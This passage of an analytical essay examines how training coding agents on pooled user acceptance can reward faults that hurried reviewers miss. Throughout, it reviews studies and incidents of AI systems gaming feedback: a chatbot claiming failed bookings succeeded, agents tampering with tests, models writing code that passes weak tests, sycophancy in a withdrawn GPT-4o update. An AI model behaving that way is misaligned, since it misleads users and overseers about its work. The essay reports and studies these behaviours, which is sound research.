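Without the developer's past acceptance rate, the network did barely better on the real mix of accepted and rejected suggestions than always predicting rejection. Only the editor version mattered more than that rate. The company told the researchers that newer editor versions came with newer versions of the model, and that acceptance fell as the model's training data went out of date. If one group of users updates its software sooner than another, a gap in their acceptance rates may come from using different models.

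The study didn't measure programming experience. Jiang and colleagues say experience within the company might influence acceptance, and they hope to examine this later. They tested the network on later decisions from the same company, so its accuracy may not carry over to users elsewhere. A new user also has no history for the network to use.

### Sessions in which the agent writes nearly everything

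Some sessions show signs of low scrutiny, although the evidence does not identify particular users as careless. *SWE-chat* sorted sessions by how much of the committed code (code saved to a project's history) came from the agent. In 41.1% of sessions the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, which the paper calls vibe coding. In another 33.9% the person and the agent both contributed, and in the remaining 25% the person wrote all the code.

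Users committed 65.0% of the lines the agent wrote in vibe-coding sessions, compared with 55.9% in shared sessions. The researchers caution that the agent may have produced better-targeted code in the vibe-coding sessions, or that users may have examined it less closely.

The researchers also ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known patterns of security faults, on each project before and after every commit. Vibe-coding commits introduced 0.47 possible vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, about 3.2 times the rate for shared commits and 3.8 times the rate for code that people wrote themselves. One would not expect so many more faults if users kept more lines only because the agent's work was better, so the comparison suggests that they checked it less carefully. This isn't conclusive, because vibe coding may be more common on projects such as websites, where Semgrep has more to find,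 and an automated warning is not always a real vulnerability.

Part of the gap in kept lines could also come from how the researchers defined the groups. When a user rewrites much of the agent's code by hand, the rewritten lines count as the user's own, and the session moves into the shared group. This also lowers the share of the agent's lines that survive. Sessions in which users changed little are therefore more likely to end up in the vibe-coding group.

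Vibe coders, like other users, corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The most common type of user, both overall and in vibe-coding sessions, was what the researchers call an expert nitpicker, who keeps a steady goal and corrects the details. But someone can complain often about how a page looks without reading the code behind it, so a log with many complaints may contain little code review.

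These categories describe sessions rather than users, and how closely a person checks the work changes with the task. Some kinds of work also draw much more criticism than others. In sessions about the visual part of websites and apps, users pushed back on 74% of prompts. A group that mostly does this work will look hard to please even if its members are no more critical than other users doing the same work.

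Who contributes to the dataset can affect acceptance more than the type of session does. Between the April and September 2026 releases, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and the share of the agent's lines that users committed rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. That rise of 15 points is larger than the 9-point gap between vibe-coding and shared sessions. Better agents may explain some of the rise, and so may the new participants. The dataset also leaves out sessions in which the user threw away everything, because nobody committed the log, and 16% of its sessions come from the project of the company that makes the logging tool.

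### Which differences are established

An acceptance rate combines the quality of the proposals someone receives with the strictness of their review. If q is the share of proposals that are sound, a the share of sound proposals the person accepts, and b the share of faulty ones they accept, then

acceptance rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose that in the invented example, a careful reviewer writes clear instructions, so 90% of the proposals she receives are sound. She accepts only the sound ones, so her acceptance rate is 90%. A quick reviewer gives vaguer instructions, and only 75% of his proposals are sound. He accepts all of those and 60% of the faulty ones, so his acceptance rate is also 90% (75% + 15%). Their logs look the same, but one in six of the proposals he accepts is faulty. Usage records contain the acceptance rate, but not the share of proposals that are sound or the rates at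 which a user accepts sound and faulty ones.

Each measured difference therefore has at least one explanation that doesn't involve scrutiny. A developer can test some of these explanations with ordinary product data.

| Measured difference | An explanation other than scrutiny | A comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Senior developers accept more from the agent | They give better instructions or easier tasks | Show both groups the same output for the same request |
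| Heavier, longer-standing users approve automatically more often | They found the setting | Compare people who joined before and after a change of default |
| Long-standing users interrupt more often | They work in longer turns, or have no prompts to refuse | Count refusals and interruptions together, per action |
| Some developers accept more week after week | The tool suits their project | Compare people on the same project and the same version |
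| Users keep more of the agent's lines in vibe-coding sessions | The agent's code was better targeted | Follow the committed code and count the faults found later |

The finding that individuals differ persistently in how they respond to inline suggestions is well supported, because accounting for those differences improved predictions of later decisions. The interface also clearly matters, since Claude Code users reject plans 13 times as often as permission prompts. The rise in both automatic approval and interruption is well measured in Claude Code under its old default, but the reasons for it are less certain. The result for programming experience comes from one study of one company's customers, and the effect is small. It is enough to reject the general claim that novices accept more, but not to show that experts generally do.

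These studies do not establish which group of users checks the agent's code least. A senior developer who accepts more proposals may be reading carefully or trusting too much, and an increase in interruptions may mean closer attention or harder tasks. Telling these explanations apart requires proposals with known faults, as in experiments that measure how many faults reviewers miss.

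## How training on pooled acceptance favours the least demanding reviewers

In principle, training coding agents on everyone's pooled acceptances can favour a worse agent if its faults are hard to see and most of the decisions come from users who check less closely and miss them.

### What raises the pooled average

To compute pooled acceptance, multiply each group's share of the decisions by that group's acceptance rate, and add up the results. With two groups, this gives

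pooled acceptance = w × (quick reviewers' rate) + (1 − w) × (careful reviewers' rate)

where w is the quick reviewers' share of the decisions. In the invented example of 400 quick reviewers and 600 careful ones, w is 0.8. An extra point of acceptance from the quick reviewers adds 0.8 points to the average, while an extra point from the careful reviewers adds only 0.2. A change that gains one point with the quick reviewers therefore raises the average unless it loses four points or more with the careful ones.

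As before, each group's acceptance rate is q × a + (1 − q) × b, where q is the share of proposals that are sound, a is the share of sound proposals the group accepts, and b, its false-accept rate, is the share of faulty proposals it accepts. Training can raise the acceptance rate by making more proposals sound, which raises q, or by making faults harder to notice, which raises b.

How far better work raises the acceptance rate depends on the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer accepts a share a of sound proposals and a share b of faulty ones. If the agent replaces a faulty proposal with a sound one in every hundred it makes, the acceptance rate rises by a − b percentage points. The rise is a full point with a reviewer who accepts every sound proposal and refuses every faulty one. It is zero with a reviewer who accepts everything, so that person's acceptances do nothing to improve the agent, however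 many there are. Hiding faults raises the rate by 1 − q points for each point it adds to b, where q is the share of proposals that are sound, so an agent that makes many mistakes gains the most from making them less visible.

Acceptance can also rise for reasons that have little to do with faults in the code. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could wrongly favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also reports how many accepted characters programmers keep. This helps with short suggestions, but programmers may also keep code that nobody has checked.

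### A worse version with a higher score

Suppose the developer in the invented example has two versions of the agent. Version A produces sound changes 60% of the time and version B only 40%, but B's faults are harder to see. Careful reviewers accept only sound changes. Quick reviewers accept 70% of A's changes and 80% of B's. If quick reviewers accept every sound change, they also accept a quarter of A's faulty changes and two-thirds of B's.

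| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers' acceptance rate | 60% | 40% |
| Quick reviewers' acceptance rate | 70% | 80% |
| Pooled acceptance (every decision counts equally) | 68% | 72% |
| User-weighted acceptance (every user counts equally) | 64% | 56% |
| Sound changes accepted per week | 18,000 | 12,000 |
| Faulty changes accepted per week | 2,400 | 9,600 |

Pooled acceptance for A is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 60% = 68%, and for B it is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%. If users are counted equally, the weights become 0.4 and 0.6, and A leads by eight points. Over a week of 30,000 decisions, B gets 1,200 more acceptances than A, even though it delivers 6,000 fewer sound changes, because reviewers accept 7,200 more faulty ones from it.

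The winner depends on w. Moving from A to B gains 10 points with the quick reviewers and loses 20 with the careful ones, so

B's lead = 10w − 20(1 − w) = 30w − 20

which is positive only when w is above two-thirds. In general, if a version gains G points with one group and loses L points with the other, it wins once the first group's share of decisions exceeds L ÷ (G + L).

The 400 quick reviewers can pass the tipping point without being a majority of users. Even at 30 decisions a week each, half their rate in the example, they would supply two-thirds of the data. The business contracts in the audit example could also decide the outcome. The versions would tie if the contracts covered half of the quick reviewers, but B would lead by nearly seven points if they covered half of the careful reviewers instead. B would gain the same lead if half of the careful reviewers stopped using the agent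 because of B's faults, so each round of training could make the next one more lopsided.

Real training makes many small adjustments rather than choosing between two finished versions. The policy gradient is an average over decisions, so it equals w times the quick reviewers' gradient plus 1 − w times the careful reviewers' gradient. Training therefore favours a small adjustment towards B under the same condition as a complete switch to B.

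Training can also turn a small difference in reward into a large change in behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, the final probability of each response is proportional to its starting probability times exp(β × reward), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to work in A's way or B's, and B's reward is 0.04 higher. The trained model then works in B's way 2.7 times as often as A's if β is 25, and about 55 times as often if β is 100.

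In their account of Composer, Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes a better model by definition. This holds for reviewers who notice the faults, but a quick reviewer's acceptance reflects only what he noticed at the time, and he may be furious a week later. A reward that also counts later signals, such as complaints and undone changes, would catch the faults that surface before the next update. The example is therefore a worst case, because acceptance is its only signal.

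### The same problem in Tab's reward

Jackson and colleagues derive Tab's 25% threshold, mentioned earlier, from their illustrative reward. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. When users differ, p is an average over the people who see the suggestion, so it depends on who uses the tool most.

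Suppose that quick reviewers accept a certain kind of suggestion 35% of the time and careful reviewers 5%. Averaged over decisions, the acceptance rate is 29%, so showing the suggestion earns an average reward of 0.04 and the model learns to show it. Averaged over users, the rate is 17%, and showing it would lose 0.08. Careful reviewers, who are six in ten users, would dismiss 19 of these suggestions for every one they accept. The tipping point is again when quick reviewers make two-thirds of the decisions, because showing the suggestion earns 0.10 with a quick reviewer and loses 0.20 with a careful one.

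This reward also gives every rejection the same 0.25 penalty. A programmer who reads each suggestion before refusing it probably loses more time than one who ignores it and keeps typing, so the calculation may still understate what the careful reviewers lose. The acceptance rates here are invented and do not estimate how often Tab shows unwanted suggestions.

### When the model cannot tell users apart

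In both examples, the model behaves the same way towards everyone, as it must when nothing in its input shows what kind of person is asking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but isn't in the model's input. The paper studies preference learning, in which people choose between pairs of responses and a model learns to score responses so that the scores best predict those choices. A developer could build such pairs from implicit signals by treating a response that a user kept as better than one that a user refused.

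Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned scores rank responses by their Borda count, which takes its name from an 18th-century voting rule. The Borda count of a response is the average share of judgements that prefer it to the alternatives:

BC(x) = (1/n) × Σ p(x, y)

Here n is the number of responses, p(x, y) is the share of judgements that prefer x to y, and the sum runs over every response y. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Fitting adjusts each score until the response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, which is its Borda count. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the Borda counts rank the responses in the same order.

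In this invented example, a user reports a bug, and the agent can respond with a thorough fix, a patch that only hides the error message, or a clarifying question. Quick reviewers prefer the patch, then the fix, then the question. Careful reviewers prefer the fix, then the question, then the patch. The table gives each response's average win rate against the other two. Leaving out a response's comparison with itself doesn't change how the responses rank.

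| Response | Quick reviewers supply 80% of judgements | Quick reviewers supply 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Patch that hides the error | 80% | 40% |
| Thorough fix | 60% | 80% |
| Clarifying question | 10% | 30% |

The patch's win rate is w and the fix's is 1 − w/2, so the patch ranks first once w exceeds two-thirds. In a direct vote between the two, the patch would win once w passed one half. The threshold is higher here because everybody prefers the fix to the question, which raises the fix's win rate. Halpern and colleagues describe this as typical of Borda count, which favours broadly acceptable responses over those with a narrow majority. This gives the careful reviewers some protection, but the patch still ranks first when w is 80%.

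The protection also depends on which alternatives are in the data. If the question were not among them, the fix would lose at any w above one half. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses and two equally common types of user. Raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. For an agent, the alternatives are whatever the current model tends to propose, so the model's habits could affect which group's favourite wins.

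Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove how much data one group needs before its ranking becomes the learned ranking in full. A share of the data above

(n − 1) ÷ (m + n)

is always enough. Here n is the number of alternatives, and m is the smallest number that the group ranks between any two alternatives on which people disagree. In the bug example, n is 3 and m is 0, because nothing stands between the patch and the fix in the quick reviewers' ranking. This gives two-thirds, the same as the direct calculation. With ten alternatives and m still at 0, the guarantee requires 90%, although a group with a smaller share can still change part of the ranking.

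Lin and Brown also trained a reward model (a model that learns to predict people's preferences) on simulated users directing simulated robots. One group supplied ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward overrated the behaviour this group wanted, such as a target speed of 0 in a task where other users wanted 5.

Comparisons record which response people prefer but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less, although low-income students need the information far more than the others mind reading it. Acceptances have the same limitation. If every rejection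 carries a penalty of 0.25, an agent loses as much for a badly named variable as for a command that would delete a database.

More data of the same kind can't solve this. Shirali and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, tell from anonymous comparisons which response has the highest average value across different types of user, so the developer needs some record of who made each judgement.

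### When the model can tell users apart

A coding agent gets many clues about its user from the wording of requests, the project's custom rules and the user's reactions earlier in the session. If these clues distinguish the groups of users, training can produce different behaviour for each group.

When a single behaviour has to serve everyone, raising one group's acceptance rate can lower another's, and the balance between them depends on w, a group's share of the decisions. When the model can identify the groups, training can raise both rates independently, and w mainly affects how quickly it does so. Jackson and colleagues report that the reward from live use of Composer is noisy and that training on it needs large batches, so a behaviour specific to a small group may take a long time to emerge. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When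 Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that such behaviour can emerge even when only 2% of the simulated users are exploitable.

In the invented example, such an agent would give version A's work to careful reviewers and version B's to quick ones. Pooled acceptance would be 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%, and user-weighted acceptance would be 68%. Both are higher than either version achieves alone, so a developer watching either average would see an improvement. The quick reviewers would still accept 9,600 faulty changes a week, and the careful reviewers, who are the most likely to notice and report the problem, would no longer encounter it. Counting users equally wouldn't help, because the agent is already doing what each group rewards.

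Most real agents probably fall in between, with clues that are informative but unreliable. The tipping point applies separately to each kind of request that the model can recognise. Suppose careful reviewers ask the agent to run the tests in half of their requests, and quick reviewers in a tenth of theirs. Quick reviewers would make 44% of the requests that mention tests, which is below the two-thirds tipping point, so training favours A's behaviour there. They would make 88% of the other requests, so training favours B's behaviour on those. A careful reviewer would get the better work only when she mentioned tests.

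Cursor may fit versions of Composer to particular organisations, which would deliberately tune each version to one group of reviewers. A company whose engineers check everything would benefit, since other people's quick approvals would no longer outweigh their judgements. A company whose engineers check little could get an agent whose work they accept but a careful reviewer would reject.

The nearest evidence from a deployed product comes from Xiaobu, the assistant on OPPO's phones, which has over 150 million monthly users. *InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that suggests queries when someone opens Xiaobu. The model receives each user's past interactions and profile, so it can partly distinguish between users. It learns from whether users click on its suggestions, and the most active users leave more records and click more often.

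Shi and colleagues gave less weight to records from groups with high click rates and more weight to the rest, then compared the reweighted model with the unweighted one on randomly assigned users. The click rate rose from 0.78% to 0.85% among people who had rarely clicked before and stayed at about 2% among frequent clickers. Training on every record equally had apparently served the less responsive users worse than necessary, even though the model had information about them.

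The result does not fully fit the simple theory. If unweighted training had maximised the pooled click rate, any change of weights should have lowered the rate or left it unchanged, but it rose from 1.06% to 1.12%. Unless the rise was due to chance, the unweighted model had missed improvements that would have made nobody worse off, perhaps because repeated records from the same active people added little information. A click also indicates only that a suggestion looked interesting, so the experiment doesn't show how training affects people who check work carefully.

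### When pooling does no harm

If every group ranks the versions in the same order, the same version wins the pooled comparison whatever the weights. Suppose the developer builds a version C whose changes are sound 70% of the time. Careful reviewers accept 70% of its changes and quick reviewers accept 85%. C beats A and B with each group, so it wins however the decisions are divided between the groups. But the groups can agree and still be wrong, because a fault that no reviewer notices will raise acceptance in all of them.

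The same principle holds for learning from comparisons. Lin and Brown prove that if every user prefers safe behaviour to unsafe behaviour strongly enough, a reward model trained on unlimited pooled data will also prefer it. In their simulations, the learned reward still ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour when one group supplied ten times as much data. By the same reasoning, if all reviewers reject code that doesn't compile, an agent won't learn to write it, even though the quick reviewers supply a large share of the data.

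Pooling can also be harmless when individuals disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that preference learning ranks responses by their average value to users if individuals' differences from that average are random and follow the same pattern for every response. Harsh and generous reviewers then balance out. This condition fails for versions A and B, because the quick reviewers give their extra approval mostly to B.

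A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every response, so it can't set each score independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank two responses in the opposite order to the one everyone prefers, because fitting other, more influential comparisons distorts their scores. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Developers should therefore check that the reward model has learned even the judgements all users share.

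Some measurements hardly change with the weighting. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) averages one measure of people's judgements in two ways, counting either every comparison or every annotator equally. The two averages differ by less than one point in each category, so prolific annotators did not distort the summary in that data. Users of a coding agent may vary much more in how much they use it than these annotators did in how many comparisons they made.

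Two groups of reviewers can rank finished models similarly and still disagree widely about individual responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines 10,461 comparisons between the outputs of six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The crowdworkers and experts often disagreed about individual comparisons, but much of this disagreement was not visible in a leaderboard of only six models. Some of it is ordinary noise, since even the two experts gave different answers half the time. But agents are trained on judgments of individual responses, so feedback from two groups could have different effects on an agent's training even if both groups agree on which finished agent is better.

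## What happened when models were trained on user approval

No published study appears to show a deployed coding agent adapting to the users who check its work least. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment with simulated users, a study in which paid evaluators judged a model's work before and after training, and a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. In each case, training on approval, or on an imitation of it, seems to have made a model better at pleasing people without making it more useful. None of the three compares careful reviewers with careless ones in a real product.

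### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

In 2024, Williams and colleagues studied what would happen if a company trained a chatbot directly on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used a language model to play the users. In each round, the chatbot talked with these simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. The updated chatbot then started the next round. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that makes well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely. KTO doesn't need a comparison between two answers to the same question, so it suits ratings that users leave one at a time. Cursor trains Composer in a similar loop, but with real users.

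The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained open model that at first behaved well in almost every case. Within a few rounds of training, it learned harmful behaviour in all four settings the researchers built.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting something harmful the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
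| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user making the harmful choice and enjoying it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The booking setting is the closest to a coding agent's work. The chatbot had a booking tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot reported the error. After training, the chatbot often said that it had made the booking. Sometimes it discouraged the trip instead, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Sometimes it kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

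A coding agent has a similar opportunity when it reports that all the tests pass and the user doesn't open the log. But the booking setting shows what can happen when no user can see the error, which is a more extreme case than a mix of users who check and users who don't.

Williams and colleagues mixed exploitable users with others only in the therapy setting. They gave each simulated user a short background. The exploitable users were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging them. The others were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while behaving appropriately with the rest. This also happened when the backgrounds did not describe the exploitable users as gullible.

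This is the strongest experimental support for the idea that a model can learn to behave differently for a small group of users when it can recognise them. Even one person acting deliberately may be able to change a model's behaviour. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single user's upvotes and downvotes could teach a model false facts and insecure coding habits.

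The exploitable users rewarded advice that harmed them, whereas quick reviewers reward code whose faults they haven't noticed. The simulation also gave exploitable users clearly different backgrounds from other users. Nobody seems to have tested whether a coding agent can recognise quick reviewers from their requests. The requests would at least give it some information about the user, whereas a model trained on paid raters' judgements usually has none about the person who will rate it.

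### Why the remedies and tests fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the harmful behaviour. Mixing standard safety data into every round of training didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the data. They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

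In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings because of the filter, but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Similarly, if a developer removed every session in which a coding agent lied about a test result, training might favour an agent that avoided running tests. This is a guess by analogy, but Composer's drift towards clarifying questions, which let it avoid risky edits, suggests the concern is realistic.

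Standard tests missed most of the damage. The researchers ran the trained models through public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and scores often barely changed, even when every simulated user had been exploitable. In the therapy setting with 2% exploitable users, the trained model scored the same as the original. This is probably because the benchmark questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety data to the training improved the benchmark scores, but the therapy conversations stayed harmful, so a developer who relied on the scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

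Reading real conversations would be a better test, but the sample has to be large. If 2% of users trigger the behaviour, a random sample of 100 conversations contains two such users on average but has a 13% chance of containing none (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Reading the model's written reasoning may not help much either, because in the therapy setting it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

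One limit of the experiment is that Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself played most of the simulated users. The researchers did not use real people because repeated releases to them would have been expensive and, in these settings, ethically doubtful. They also called the advice setting unrealistic because the harmful choices turned out well for the user at first. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version, but all of these models are small and old by 2026 standards.

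Later researchers have built better tests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with real participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed. Such tests could catch behaviour that the older benchmarks missed, but they evaluate finished models, so they don't show the effects of training on user feedback.

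### Evaluators with ten minutes to check a program

Simulated users can't show whether real people would be fooled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 45 evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to raise a reward that imitates human judgements. The evaluators judged the model's work before and after training, under a time limit, but did not supply the reward.

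In the programming task, the model wrote Python solutions to algorithmic problems. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of its problem's tests, which numbered 34 on average. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators).

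The other task was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer. Here the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False-accept rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
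| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false-accept rates cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed.

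On the programming task, nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes when evaluating the trained model's programs than the original model's, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's faulty programs often passed every test that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first one. The trained model's faulty programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had trouble reading them and relied on tests instead. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

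Wen and colleagues also trained a model on correctness, and its wrong answers misled people far less. This suggests that the weak reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

The programming evaluators were more like careful reviewers than quick ones, since they had ten minutes for each program, could run it, and earned more for correct verdicts. If training can get faulty code past people like this, the assumption in the invented example that careful reviewers accept only sound changes was too generous.

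If careful reviewers instead miss 10% of version A's faulty changes and 28% of version B's, an 18-point rise like the one in the programming task, they accept 64% of A's changes and about 57% of B's, instead of 60% and 40%. Version B, which produces more faulty code, then has the higher pooled acceptance rate once quick reviewers supply 42% of the decisions, instead of 67%. If every user counts equally, A still leads, but by 0.3 points instead of 8.

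Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, so their study doesn't show whether training exploits weak evaluators more than strong ones. It also used 7-billion-parameter models, which were far less capable than the agents of 2026.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the reported effect may come from major bugs in the code. In the question task, the code cut the passages so short that nearly nine in ten lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded convincing. Carroll also co-led the experiment with simulated users, so he does not doubt that user feedback can teach a model to manipulate people.

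The critics reran one of the two question experiments with the full passages, a newer model and revised instructions. The model's accuracy rose above 70%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, which had been the sign of cheating. That sign was also absent when they kept the new model and instructions but went back to missing and shortened passages, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. The original result therefore seems fragile, but the critics did not repeat the part of the study with human evaluators.

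The original team replied that they left the information out on purpose, because real judges with little time can't check a long document either. This setup is a reasonable model of a hurried reviewer, but a poor way to estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong.

The programming result is the most relevant one for coding agents, and criticism has weakened it but not refuted it. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The critics did not rerun the training, and they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. Other researchers still rely on the study. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats it as the closest earlier result to its own work on invented references, which look real until somebody checks them.

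### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after giving user approval more weight in training. It then withdrew the update because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

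OpenAI's update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

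Before release, the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated evaluations were generally favourable. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It relied on the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the problem was clear from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

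The Decoder, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reported that the version OpenAI favoured in its A/B tests won because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. If this is right, approval affected the product twice, first through the training reward and again when the company chose which version to release. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, a forum post, argues that keeping only the updates that raise a usage measure also optimises on users. A company could therefore remove user ratings from its reward and still select for the same behaviour.

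OpenAI announced several changes:

- Problems such as sycophancy, hallucination and unreliability can block a release even if the A/B tests look good.
- Hands-on testing by experts counts for more in the decision.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Some users can volunteer to try a model early and comment on it.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose from several default personalities. Choosing a personality could help people with different tastes, but not a user who prefers the flattering one and is harmed by it.

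Neither account describes the people who supplied the ratings. OpenAI did not publish how many people rated answers, whether a few of them supplied most of the ratings, or how they differed from the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It also did not describe the people in the A/B test, who may have included too many heavy users if the test was short.

The ratings may have come mainly from an unusual minority who enjoy flattery. But most people may also like agreement in the moment, in which case a representative sample would have led to the same update. OpenAI's explanation is closer to the second possibility, since the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and didn't mention unusual raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also looks for the cause in the preference data and how they tilt the reward.

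*RLHS* (2025) supports the explanation based on timing with an experiment in which 200 online participants used chatbots in a marketplace setting. Their satisfaction with a model trained on immediate feedback fell sharply in hindsight. A second model, trained with simulated hindsight, scored much better on these later ratings, although the first model scored slightly higher on immediate satisfaction.

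The study is directly relevant to coding agents, because faults in their code often surface after the user has accepted it. It doesn't show that some users give worse signals than others, because it measured the effect of when people judged, not how carefully they judged.

### Cursor's case for real users

In their account of Composer, Jackson and colleagues at Cursor argue that training on live use makes it harder for a model to get away with exploiting its reward. In a simulated environment, they say, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are "less forgiving" because they need the work done, so each attempted exploit becomes a bug report that the engineers can use to improve the training. They accept that training on a whole product also gives the model more ways to exploit its reward, from how the software collects data to the rules that turn the data into a score.

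The claim about simulated environments is well supported. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes coding agents that passed tests by looking up the published solution or tampering with the tests. Across three benchmarks, 28.57% of the agent's attempts counted as solved only because of such tricks. After the team added a judge of task quality and a monitor of the agent's behaviour, that share fell to 0.56%, and the share solved without them rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

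The Qwen Team also gives the best evidence that training on users' reactions can improve a coding agent. It calls users "the most faithful verifiers" and trained a model on the labelled reactions of the company's senior engineers. The method, Span-KTO, makes the work that preceded a positive reaction more likely and the work that preceded a complaint less likely. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which treats all the work alike, Span-KTO raised the success rate from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark.

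These benchmarks don't depend on user approval, so the agent can't have improved its scores merely by becoming more pleasing. The result supports Cursor's view that user feedback contains useful information about quality. But the feedback came from senior engineers whose labelled reactions included nearly six complaints for every approval, which makes them very unlike quick reviewers. The method also learns from recorded sessions, so the result doesn't show what would happen over many rounds in which users respond to each new version.

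Cursor's own examples give its argument less support. The engineers noticed Composer's clarifying questions "through monitoring", and they include a chart of the share of responses that contained edits. They don't say that user complaints alerted them. If users had objected strongly enough, and the reward had fully counted their objections, the habit would have stopped increasing the reward without any intervention. Instead, the engineers had to change the reward. They don't explain how they noticed the other exploit, the deliberately broken tool calls, which the reward never counted.

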